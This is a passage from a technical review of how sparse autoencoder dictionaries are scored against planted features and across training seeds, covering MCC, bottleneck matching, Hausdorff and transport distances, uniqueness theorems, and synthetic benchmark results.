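The two errors can rank dictionaries in opposite order. Here are two attempts to learn ten perpendicular features:

| Learned dictionary | MCC | Signed-permutation error | Worst-direction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine exact latents and one perpendicular to every feature | 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| Ten latents, each a feature mixed with its own noise, at a cosine of 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.63 |

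The dictionary with nine exact latents is better on average, but it misses one feature completely, while the noisy dictionary recovers every feature, though only approximately.

A bound on the worst direction's error is a stronger guarantee than a bound on the MCC. If every direction is within ε of its partner, the MCC is at least 1 − ε²/2, but a high MCC only weakly limits how far any one direction can be from its partner. With 10,000 features, an MCC of 0.999 means a signed-permutation error of 20, which is enough for ten features to be missing altogether.

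But the worst-direction error is a poor score for trained autoencoders. A single missing feature can raise it to its maximum of about 1.41, however well the autoencoder has learned the other 9,999.

### Bottleneck matching

It is tempting to run the Hungarian algorithm and read off the worst pair. That can overstate the worst-direction error, as in this table of cosines:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
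|---|---|---|
| Planted feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Planted feature 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The Hungarian algorithm selects the diagonal because its cosines sum to 1.70, compared with 1.60 for the other pairing. The worst pair on the diagonal has a cosine of 0.70, which is a distance of 0.77. Both distances in the other pairing are 0.63, so the worst-direction error is 0.63.

Bottleneck matching finds the complete one-to-one pairing whose lowest cosine is as high as possible. A binary search can find it by setting a threshold, discarding every cosine below it, and checking whether the remaining entries still allow a complete pairing. If they do, the search raises the threshold, and otherwise it lowers it. The best threshold is always one of the cosines in the table, so 512 features and 512 latents give 262,144 candidates. Halving the candidates with each check, the search takes 18 checks.

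A similar check improves an older score, the detection rate. Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif, in *On the Need for Metrics in Dictionary Learning Assessment*, describe the usual practice of counting a planted feature as recovered if its cosine with its partner is above 0.99, an angle of less than about 8°. They show that the result can depend on the pairing. In their example with three features, the greedy method matches feature 1 with latent 1 at a cosine of 0.998. This leaves feature 2 unrecovered, because latent 1 was the only latent close enough to it, at 0.997. Feature 1 could have used latent 2, at 0.996, so a better pairing recovers all three features instead of two. Defining the rate by the largest possible number of pairs above the threshold removes this ambiguity, though a latent at 0.989 still doesn't count.

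### The Hausdorff distance

Some distances need no pairing. The one-sided Hausdorff distance from the planted dictionary to the learned one is the largest distance from any planted feature to its nearest latent. *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (2019) calls it an asymmetric metric, because swapping the two sets can change the value. If an autoencoder has found every feature but also has a useless latent perpendicular to all of them, the distance is 0 from features to latents and 1.41 from latents to features. The ordinary Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two one-sided distances.

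The Hausdorff distance is the worst-case version of the best-match scores, and it fails in the same case. In the crowded pair, one latent lies halfway between two features whose cosine similarity is 0.9, and two latents share the third feature. Every feature has a latent within 0.23 and every latent has a feature within 0.23, so the Hausdorff distance is only 0.23. The worst-direction error is 1.41, because one of the two duplicates has to pair with a feature perpendicular to it. With equal widths, the two distances agree whenever the planted features are more than twice the Hausdorff distance apart, by the earlier separation argument.

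### Optimal transport and unequal widths

Optimal transport keeps track of numbers, as matching does, but allows a direction to be divided among several partners. Chevallier and colleagues give each of the m planted features a weight of 1/m and each of the m′ latents a weight of 1/m′. They then look for the cheapest way to move one set of weights onto the other. If T(i, j) is the weight that moves between feature i and latent j, and d(i, j) = √(2 − 2|cos|) is the distance between them, the transport distance is

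W = [the smallest possible sum of T(i, j) × d(i, j)ᵖ]^(1/p),

where p is 1 or more. (The paper also says that all entries of T are equal. It can't mean this literally, since that would leave nothing to minimize and put a dictionary at a positive distance from itself.)

With equal widths, Birkhoff's theorem applies again, and some one-to-one pairing is always among the cheapest solutions. For p = 2, W² is then exactly 2 − 2 × MCC. Transport adds something only when the widths differ, as they do here with ten perpendicular planted features:

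| Learned dictionary | MCC, divided by smaller width | Average cosine under transport | W, with p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 latents, two exact copies of each feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 latents, all features found, ten extra copies of one | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 20 latents, all features found, ten useless | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One exact latent | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.34 |

The MCC is perfect in every row. Transport gives the rows different scores, but not always sensible ones. A feature weighs 1/10 and a latent 1/20, so a distance of 0 requires exactly two latents per feature. Copies add nothing to the distance if the autoencoder spreads them evenly across the features, but they add almost as much as useless latents if they all match the same feature. With two features and three latents, even a dictionary of exact copies can't reach a distance of 0, because the latents matching a feature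 weigh a third or two-thirds in total instead of the required half.

Equal weights thus require a fixed number of copies per feature, set by the ratio of widths, which hardly anyone would want. Chevallier and colleagues suggest weighting directions by how often they occur or how much energy they carry, and Suvorikova and colleagues use energy weights for autoencoders. *Probabilistic frames* (2011) makes a similar case for transport between frames, which are sets of directions that span a space, because the standard distance depends on the order of the directions and requires equal numbers of them.

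Chevallier and colleagues tested their transport distance on 50 random directions in 20 dimensions, with 1,500 noisy data points that each combined three directions. At the highest noise level, the detection rate was zero. The transport distance still gave usable values, which did not depend on the noise level. They count this independence as an advantage, which is debatable because a good distance should increase if noise makes the learned directions worse.

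Transport also works when each feature spans more than one direction. Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif (2013), in *Metrics for Multivariate Dictionaries*, study signals with several channels, such as recordings from many electrodes on the scalp. They compute distances from the angles between the subspaces that the features span, then apply transport to those distances. If two latents span the plane of a two-dimensional feature but lie at 45° to the planted axes, the distance is 0 because the planes coincide. As with the block version of the Amari index, this requires knowing which latents belong together.

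### Which distances obey the triangle inequality?

A distance obeys the triangle inequality if going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Under such a distance, two autoencoders that are both close to the planted dictionary must be close to each other, so a large distance between them shows that at least one is far from the planted dictionary.

With equal widths, √(2 − 2 × MCC) is a transport distance and obeys the triangle inequality. If two autoencoders have a PW-MCC of 0.80, the distance between them is 0.63. At least one must then be 0.32 or more from the planted dictionary, so its GT-MCC is at most 0.95. The quantity 1 − MCC doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For three dictionaries that each contain a single direction, at 0°, 30° and 60°, it is 0.13 between neighbors but 0.50 between the first and last, which is more than the sum of the two smaller values.

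The worst-direction error also satisfies the triangle inequality, because we can chain the pairing from A to B with the pairing from B to C, and each direction's error is then at most the sum of its errors in the two pairings. The Hausdorff distance satisfies the inequality too, as *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries* (2018) notes, and this distance can compare dictionaries of unequal widths.

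Averages of best matches can violate the triangle inequality. An earlier distance by Skretting and Engan resembles CorrIndex but averages angles instead of 1 minus the cosine. Chevallier and colleagues write that it obeys the triangle inequality when the widths are equal, but this is not always true. If u and v are perpendicular directions, the distance between {u, u, v} and {u, v, v} is 0, yet {u, u, u} is 15° from {u, u, v} and 30° from {u, v, v}. The inequality would still fail if the repeated directions differed slightly.

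### The spark condition and uniqueness

Distance to the planted dictionary is a fair test only if the data determine that dictionary. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove that data can do so if the planted dictionary meets the spark condition, which says that no data point can be written as two different combinations of at most k directions. Equivalently, any 2k directions must be linearly independent. Three directions in a plane at 120° to each other meet the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because one of them is minus the sum of the other two.

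Song and colleagues rely on this theorem, under which any two exact factorizations of enough varied k-sparse samples agree up to order and scale. Their version requires both dictionaries to meet the spark condition, but the original requires this only of the planted one.

The proof is easy for k = 1. Every data point is then a multiple of one planted direction, and the other dictionary must also represent it with one column. Two planted directions can't share a column, because they would have to be parallel, so the columns of the two dictionaries match one to one.

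For larger k, Hillar and Sommer make k × C(d, k) data points from each group of k features, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of d features. The other dictionary has only C(d, k) groups of its own, so at least k of these points must use the same group. Those k points determine the subspace that both groups span. Once all the subspaces match, their intersections give the individual feature directions.

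The total is k × C(d, k)² points. For d = 16 and k = 3, there are 560 groups of 1,680 points each, or 940,800 points in all. Song and colleagues used 50,000 points, about a nineteenth as many, in their well-known synthetic test with the same d and k.

The planted dictionary is still almost certainly the only exact answer in Song and colleagues' test. Hillar and Sommer also prove that, for a given dictionary, four random codes per group are enough for uniqueness with probability one. That is 2,240 points for 560 groups, whereas the test has 50,000 points, or about 89 per group when spread at random. Hillar and Sommer draw codes uniformly and Song and colleagues from a Gaussian, but the argument works for any continuous distribution. A low score would therefore suggest a problem with the autoencoder or its training.

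Requiring several points from every possible group of active features is impractical for larger dictionaries. With 512 features and five active at a time (k = 5), the requirement rises from four points per group to six, for a total of 1.7 trillion points. The n log n result of Spielman and colleagues suggests that far fewer are enough, although they prove it only for square dictionaries.

### Uniqueness with noise

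*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theorem to imperfect reconstruction. If the learned dictionary reproduces every noiseless data point to within a small enough ε, then every planted direction is within a constant times ε of its rescaled partner.

The paper illustrates why ε, the allowed reconstruction error, must be small with two perpendicular features that never occur together. A latent at half their sum reconstructs either one with an error of 0.71, so a learner allowed errors of this size need not learn them separately. For two features with a cosine of 0.9, the same calculation gives 0.22. The tolerable error depends on half the distance between the two closest features, so the data must be less noisy when features are closer together.

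The theorem requires d(k − 1) × C(d, k) + d points, which is 17,936 for d = 16 and k = 3. The test by Song and colleagues has 50,000, but the theorem also requires a minimum number in certain groups. If we arrange the 16 features in a circle, each of the 16 groups of three neighboring features needs 1,121 points. The test has about 89 per group, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow the learned dictionary to be too wide, though the guarantee weakens quickly. In the same arrangement, each extra latent reduces the number of features guaranteed to have a close partner by two. The guarantee covers at least 14 of the 16 features with 17 latents, at least eight with 20, and none with 24. The result is one-sided, since the leftover latents can point anywhere.

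### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

These theorems compare a learned dictionary with a planted one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* instead compares two autoencoders of the same width trained on the same data. It proves that, under the following assumptions, some signed permutation brings every direction of one close to its partner in the other, and the codes close as well:

- Take the latents active on any two data points together. The squared length of any weighted sum of their directions must be between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of the squared weights, for some δ below 1.
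- For every latent, there are two data points on which it is the only active latent in common. For any two latents, there are also two data points that share no active latents, with one of the pair active on each.
- The reconstruction error is below a small limit on every data point.
- The data are bounded, the codes vary enough within each set of active latents, and they are the best possible codes for that set.

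The assumptions are demanding. The first two together imply that no two latents have an absolute cosine above δ, so a pair of nearly opposite latents makes the bound almost useless. This is one reason the paper allows negative codes. An autoencoder that correctly learned a general feature and a specific one that never occurs without it would also violate the assumptions, because the specific latent could never be the only one in common.

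The limit on the error is stricter still. For 40 active latents and activations of length 1, the paper's formula allows an error of at most 0.7% of that length, even if the latents are perfectly perpendicular. The paper's autoencoders had errors of around 40% on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Lower error also didn't bring more agreement between runs. A variant with a more powerful encoder had the lowest error, but its one-to-one score between runs was 0.797, compared with 0.813 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

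After the paper was accepted, its authors formalized the main parts of the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found that the original assumption about varied codes was too weak. The version above includes their correction.

The theorem does not establish whether the shared dictionary is the true one, since two runs can learn the same merger. It covers only the autoencoders' training distribution, and the experiments include only TopK-style models.

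The paper also proves that identical dictionaries don't guarantee identical codes. If four directions lie in one plane, an autoencoder can rebuild a point in that plane from two of them or from the other two. Two autoencoders could have a distance of 0 by every measure above and still activate different latents on the same data. Such a dictionary violates the spark condition for k = 2.

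## Experiments with planted features

Even when the planted dictionary is the only good answer, training may not find it. Song and colleagues ran a small test on data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions, using autoencoders with 16 latents. A TopK autoencoder recovered the planted dictionary, with a GT-MCC of 0.97. A standard autoencoder, which combines ReLU with a penalty on large codes, reached 0.72 during training but then fell to 0.63, so some other dictionary seems to score better than the planted one on its training objective.

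Song and colleagues take the gap as support for the uniqueness theorem, which assumes a fixed limit on the number of active latents, as in TopK. But the signs of the codes may explain part of the gap. Half of the planted codes are negative, so a standard autoencoder would need 32 latents to cover both signs of the 16 features, twice as many as it had. The paper's proofs use a TopK encoder that keeps the sign of each code, although its description of the architecture mentions a ReLU. If the TopK autoencoder in the test kept signs, it had an advantage unrelated to the limit on active latents. The score of 0.63 is also not far above what random directions would get in so few dimensions.

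### More latents than features, and fewer

In those tests the number of latents equaled the number of features. Song and colleagues also trained TopK autoencoders that were too wide or too narrow, with eight features active at a time:

| Planted features | Latents | GT-MCC | PW-MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The wide autoencoders found the features well but agreed much less with each other. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, meaning that several latents match the same feature about equally well, so different runs learn different but equally valid dictionaries.

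Near-copies alone wouldn't lower the agreement. If every run had two close copies of each feature, the matching could pair the copies in any order and PW-MCC would stay high. PW-MCC falls only if the runs distribute their copies differently, say three for one feature and one for another, or if the surplus latents aren't close copies.

GT-MCC also averages over only the 80 latents matched to features, while PW-MCC averages over all 160. Suppose two latents from different runs each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same feature, and their errors are unrelated. Their cosine with each other is then about 0.95² = 0.90. If 80 pairs score 0.90, the other 80 must average 0.64 to bring PW-MCC down to 0.77. On these assumptions, most of the disagreement comes from latents that GT-MCC leaves out.

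For the narrow autoencoders, the same calculation gives 0.75² = 0.56, close to the observed 0.60. Judging from these averages alone, the two runs could have learned either the same 80 features with independent errors or partly different features, since 80 latents can't represent 800 features separately.

A related experiment shows that agreement can rise without any improvement in recovery. Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into equally common clusters and drew the active features of each data point from a single cluster. Going from one cluster to 100 raised PW-MCC from 0.62 to 0.67, while GT-MCC stayed at about 0.74. (These runs used 20 dimensions, where even random latents would have a GT-MCC of roughly 0.67.)

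### The number of active latents

A TopK autoencoder also needs a value for k, the number of latents it may use per data point. In another test, Song and colleagues planted 40 features in 8 dimensions, with eight active at a time, and trained autoencoders with 40 latents and different values of k. GT-MCC was highest at k = 8, the true number. It fell steeply for smaller values and more gently for larger ones. They therefore suggest setting k to about 1.2 to 1.5 times the suspected true number when in doubt.

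That advice comes from an experiment with an odd design. Any eight linearly independent directions can reconstruct every point in eight dimensions exactly, so perfect reconstruction at k = 8 doesn't require the planted dictionary. The spark condition also fails, because 16 directions can't be linearly independent in eight dimensions. The peak may be real, but the uniqueness theorem doesn't explain it, and the peak might move in a setting where the theorem applies.

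### Common and rare features

In natural language, a few words are very common and most are rare. A Zipf distribution describes this pattern, with frequency falling as a power of rank. With an exponent of 1, the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, and the tenth a tenth as often.

Song and colleagues applied such a distribution to ten clusters of 80 features each and trained autoencoders with 80 latents. After matching latents to features, they counted how many latents each cluster had received. The count grew roughly with the 1.34th power of the cluster's frequency, which gives common clusters more than their proportional share:

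| Cluster's rank | Share of data points | Latents if proportional | Latents under the fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 27 | 36 |
| 2 | 17% | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 7% | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 3% | 3 | 2 |

GT-MCC was also higher for the common clusters. This is plausible because training minimizes the average error over all data points, and a latent for a common cluster reduces the error on more of them. For other Zipf exponents between 1 and 2, the fitted power ranged from 1.26 to 1.46. However, the allocation was less skewed when Song and colleagues looked at which clusters activated each latent, so one-to-one matching may exaggerate the effect.

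They use this result to explain why an autoencoder that is too narrow overall might still have more latents than it needs for the most common features. That can't happen with these ten clusters, because each has 80 features and the whole autoencoder has only 80 latents. Even the most common cluster gets only 36 latents.

It can happen in the paper's largest test, which has 1,000 latents and 50,000 clusters of eight features. The latents that fired more often had more similar partners in the other run. But the training set had only 100,000 data points, and by the paper's frequency formula about four-fifths of the clusters should occur less than once in a set that size, so no autoencoder of any width could learn their features.

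### SynthSAEBench

These tests have few dimensions, and their features are independent apart from the clusters. SynthSAEBench, the larger benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is closer to a language model. About 34 of its 16,384 features are active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. In its 768 dimensions, random directions would have an MCC of only about 0.15, so the score is much easier to interpret.

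Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each:

- **Standard**, with ReLU and a penalty on large codes.
- **JumpReLU**, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it.
- **BatchTopK**, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of data points instead of the number for each point.
- **Matryoshka**, a BatchTopK autoencoder whose first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each be able to rebuild the data without the rest.
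- **Matching pursuit**, which has no separate encoder. It picks the latent closest to the data point, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process with what is left.

Each type was trained with five random seeds at several sparsity levels, from 15 to 45 active latents. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC even though their reconstructions were poor. Matching pursuit had the best reconstructions but a poor MCC.

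Absorption helps explain the Matryoshka result. If a specific latent takes over part of a general feature, the full autoencoder can still reconstruct the data, but the first 128 latents can't if the specific latent isn't among them. The nested objective therefore favors a general latent that fires whenever its feature is present. But the latents have to work for several reconstructions at once, so they can't be optimal for the full one.

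Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined matching pursuit by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap grew, the MCC of matching pursuit fell but its reconstructions improved, whereas those of the other types got worse. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between features. Choosing 25 directions one after another, each to reduce the remaining error, is easier in 256 dimensions than in 1,536, whether or not the directions are the true ones.

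The ranking also depends on the planted data. When each feature's strength varied much more between data points, standard autoencoders had the best MCC. More variation raised the MCC of every type of autoencoder but made the latents worse at detecting their features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure detection by the F1 score, which is high only if a latent fires on most of the points that contain its feature and on few others. On the main benchmark, the best autoencoders reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contain enough information for better detection.

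### What uniqueness adds

The MCC here is an average over the latents, and a middling value can arise in very different ways. Feature uniqueness, the share of latents whose best matches are distinct, helps to tell them apart:

| Learned dictionary of 4,096 latents | MCC | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Every latent has a cosine of 0.75 with a different feature | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 71% of latents exactly match different features, and the rest are copies of them | 0.75 | 0.71 |
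| Random directions | 0.15 | 0.88 |

In the second row, one-to-one matching must pair each copy with a feature not matched to any other latent. The best available feature typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with the copy, so the MCC is 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.15 = 0.75. Uniqueness shows that duplication is the problem.

The last row shows why uniqueness does not measure recovery. If each of 4,096 latents picks one of 16,384 features at random, they pick about 3,620 different features, or 88% as many as there are latents. A uniqueness of 0.88 would therefore be a bad sign for an autoencoder meant to learn separate features, because a dictionary that has learned nothing gets the same value. The random level also depends on the widths, and is only 0.63 when there are as many latents as features.

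### A conflicting ranking

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) scored four types of autoencoder on the same benchmark in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but they used the best-match score instead of the MCC and ranked Matryoshka last. Explained variance is the share of the data's variation that the reconstruction captures.

| Autoencoder | Best-match score, 20 active | Best-match score, 100 active | Explained variance, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active |
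|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK in SynthSAEBench, so their results don't contradict TopK's lead. The two papers do conflict over Matryoshka, which beat JumpReLU and BatchTopK in one and lost to both in the other.

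Sparsity is an unlikely explanation, because Matryoshka is last in the table at both 20 and 100 active latents, and the range Chanin and Garriga-Alonso covered, 15 to 45, includes 20.

The direction of averaging alone can't explain it either. If the autoencoders in the table had 4,096 latents and the average ran over latents, the average could not be lower than the MCC. But *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which trained the same five types as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with their recommended settings, reports MCCs of at least 0.56 for all its autoencoders, including Matryoshka. A score of 0.31 would then mean that the training had gone very differently.

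Now suppose the average ran over the planted features, as in Korznikov and colleagues' formula. With 4,096 latents, at least three-quarters of the features have no latent of their own, and their best matches have a cosine of only about 0.13. If the latents match the other quarter with an average cosine of 0.75, the score is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.13 = 0.29. That is close to the lowest scores in the table, so a low score could simply be due to the autoencoder being narrow.

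But this can't be right for TopK. By the earlier bound, a latent shared by two of this benchmark's features typically has a cosine of at most about 0.76 with each. Even 8,192 latents, each shared by two features, would therefore score only about 0.76, so a score of 0.825 requires more than 8,192 latents.

So if the average ran over planted features, at least the TopK autoencoder was more than twice as wide as those Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained. Korznikov and colleagues don't state the width, but in their own synthetic test they used as many latents as features, which would mean 16,384 here.

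The best-match score itself rewards mixing to some extent, which could favor the other types. In the earlier example from *Feature Hedging*, a latent that mixes two features has cosines of 0.970 and 0.243 with them. A clean latent would have a cosine of 1 with the first feature, and the second feature's best match would be another latent, with a cosine of about 0.13. Mixing therefore raises the two features' combined score by 0.08. If all 4,096 latents mixed features in this way, the average over 16,384 features would rise by only 0.02. That could reverse the order of BatchTopK and Matryoshka at 20 active latents, where the difference is 0.013, but not the larger gaps.

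Width and training are therefore more likely explanations than the choice between best-match and one-to-one scoring. Width could matter because a narrow autoencoder has to mix features that a wide one can keep separate, and Matryoshka's first 128 latents have to act as a very narrow autoencoder regardless of the total number of latents. Training could matter because some Matryoshka latents almost never fired, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the training objective to revive them.

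Korznikov and colleagues' own test also suggests that training can cause poor recovery. They planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, each active in 0.625% of data points, and gave the autoencoders 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if its best match had a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but BatchTopK recovered only three while explaining about 67% of the variance.

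They attribute the difference to TopK's stricter limit, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. However, the number of active features varies between data points, typically from about 15 to 25, which should suit BatchTopK better than TopK. BatchTopK's complete failure here looks more like a training problem than a flaw in the design, especially since it does reasonably well on SynthSAEBench.

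When Korznikov and colleagues made some features much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. One-to-one matching would probably give similar recovery rates, because a single latent is unlikely to match two features. A typical feature in this test has a cosine of about 0.34 with its nearest neighbor, so a latent halfway between the two would have a cosine of 0.82 with each, barely above the threshold.

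None of these studies reports both a best-match score and a one-to-one score for the same trained autoencoders, so they don't show directly how much the choice of score matters. Song and colleagues come closest. They plot how similar all 160 latents are to the 80 planted features, but give only the one-to-one average as a number.

### GT-MCC as a standard of truth

Researchers usually compare autoencoders for language models with SAEBench, a suite of indirect tests that don't require known features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used planted features to check these tests. It trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests, and checked whether each test ranked the autoencoders in the same order as GT-MCC. It also compared the rankings with those from GT-F1, which measures how well the latents detect their features.

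The three tests work as follows:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier to detect a concept from a small number of latents.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** (TPP) switches off the latents most important for one class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for related classes.
- **Spurious correlation removal** (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies on an irrelevant attribute, switches off the latents linked to that attribute, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

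The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order:

| Test | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features with and without a latent | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
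| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The paper recommends sparse probing and advises against TPP and SCR. The case against SCR with 500 latents is strong, because autoencoders that are better by either standard get lower scores. Even with ten latents, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher on SCR than an artificial one with exact features and exact codes.

TPP with 500 latents looks fairly good when judged by GT-MCC but bad when judged by GT-F1. The two standards differ because GT-F1 penalizes latents that fire too often, while GT-MCC uses only the decoder. As the number of active latents increased, GT-MCC mostly rose or stayed level, but GT-F1 fell for four of the five types. Sparse probing also doesn't penalize latents that fire too often, since its classifier can learn a higher threshold, which may partly explain why it agrees better with GT-MCC.

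The paper also reports the same comparison on three variants of the benchmark. The correlation between SCR and GT-MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, which the paper presents as further evidence that SCR is unreliable. But each variant had only five trained autoencoders, and rank correlations based on five points vary widely by chance.

One of the paper's controls shows a more basic limit of GT-MCC. It shuffles a trained autoencoder's decoder directions among the latents, so that a latent that detects one feature adds another feature's direction to the reconstruction. This breaks the autoencoder, but GT-MCC doesn't change because the decoder still contains the same directions. On the language model Gemma-2-2b, the same shuffle cut the score on a test of editing facts through latents from 0.70 to 0.29.

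## Experiments that match autoencoders trained from different seeds

Because language models have no planted features to compare a dictionary with, researchers train the same autoencoder more than once, changing only the random seed that sets its initial weights, and match the resulting dictionaries with each other. If the data and the training objective determined a single dictionary, every run would produce the same features, though possibly in a different order.

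In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, whose final version appeared in 2026, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. A latent counted as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. In a pair of runs, 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

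The distribution of cosines had two peaks, one for close matches and one for pairs with little in common. Requiring the two matchings to agree was strict, but it probably excluded few good pairs, since the average cosine was 0.72 where the matchings agreed and 0.33 where they didn't.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders and compared all nine. About 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If each latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in every comparison, independently of the others, only about 1% would have gone unmatched eight times. So largely the same latents fail to reappear each time. The share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. That suggests some latents would have no counterpart however many runs were added, although nine runs are few to extrapolate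 from.

Many of the unmatched latents still had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately when the latent would fire. Its assigned partner in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on word fragments, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations and not a complete list of the model's features.

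### An average of 0.8 and a share of 42%

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the right design can achieve high consistency. Their TopK autoencoders reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, far higher than random directions would score.

An average cosine and a share above a threshold can give very different impressions of the same dictionaries:

| Cosines of the matched pairs | Average | Share at 0.7 or above |
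|---|---|---|
| 42% at 0.95, 58% at 0.30 | 0.57 | 42% |
| 42% at 0.98, 58% at 0.69 | 0.81 | 42% |
| All at 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |

A pair with a cosine of 0.69 counts as 0.69 in the average but as zero under the 0.7 threshold. An average of 0.82 guarantees only that at least 39% of pairs reach 0.7, so the two published results could in principle describe the same pair of dictionaries.

The autoencoders of Song and colleagues seem to have been more consistent than those of Paulo and Belrose. Song and colleagues report that 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs on Pythia-160M (83%) had a cosine of at least 0.58. Given the average of 0.82, at least 54% of the pairs must have reached 0.7, though the encoder test would lower that share by an unknown amount. The pairs of Paulo and Belrose can't have averaged more than about 0.72, which was the average for the pairs on which the two matchings agreed.

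The set-ups differed in several ways that could explain this. Song and colleagues used half as many latents and a different part of the model, the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. They also tried several sparsity levels and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia-160M, that was 20 active latents, the lowest number they tried. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between runs falls as the width or the number of active latents rises, so the smaller width and the low number of active latents should both have increased the overlap. Song and colleagues also trained on only 500 million tokens, which should have reduced it, because longer training increased the overlap.

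Both results are therefore credible, but 0.82 comes from settings selected for consistency, so it is closer to what careful design can achieve than to a typical autoencoder's result.

### Which latents reappear

Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from their TopK autoencoders by how often the latents fired, using the less active latent of each pair:

| Firings per million tokens | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
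|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This trend is expected, because latents that fire often have more chances to learn from the data. But frequency is a poor predictor of whether a particular latent has a close counterpart. In the two rarest groups the standard deviation was almost 0.3, so some rare latents must have had close counterparts while others had none. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active latents had counterparts in every run, but that many unmatched latents fired more often than the typical matched one.

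The cosine does seem to track meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model describe the latents and rate how similar the two descriptions in a pair were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, and pairs at 0.58 or above averaged 8.3. (Similar descriptions don't guarantee that two latents affect the model in the same way, which takes ablation tests to establish.)

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 with that latent's. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs, much higher than the 42% on Pythia-160M, but this test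 ignores the encoder.

Switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to how a word is spelled, for example to words beginning with "Tor".

Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the runs are more similar than a comparison of single directions suggests. The unstable latents of one run lie mostly in the same subspace as those of another, so the two runs may have learned different axes for the same space, like the rotated dictionary discussed earlier. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the shared subspace is so large. By the paper's measure, the unstable directions occupy 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, and two runs can share a space of that size while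 learning almost entirely different directions within it.

A control experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights gives stronger support for comparing seeds at all. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, so an interpretable latent isn't necessarily reproducible.

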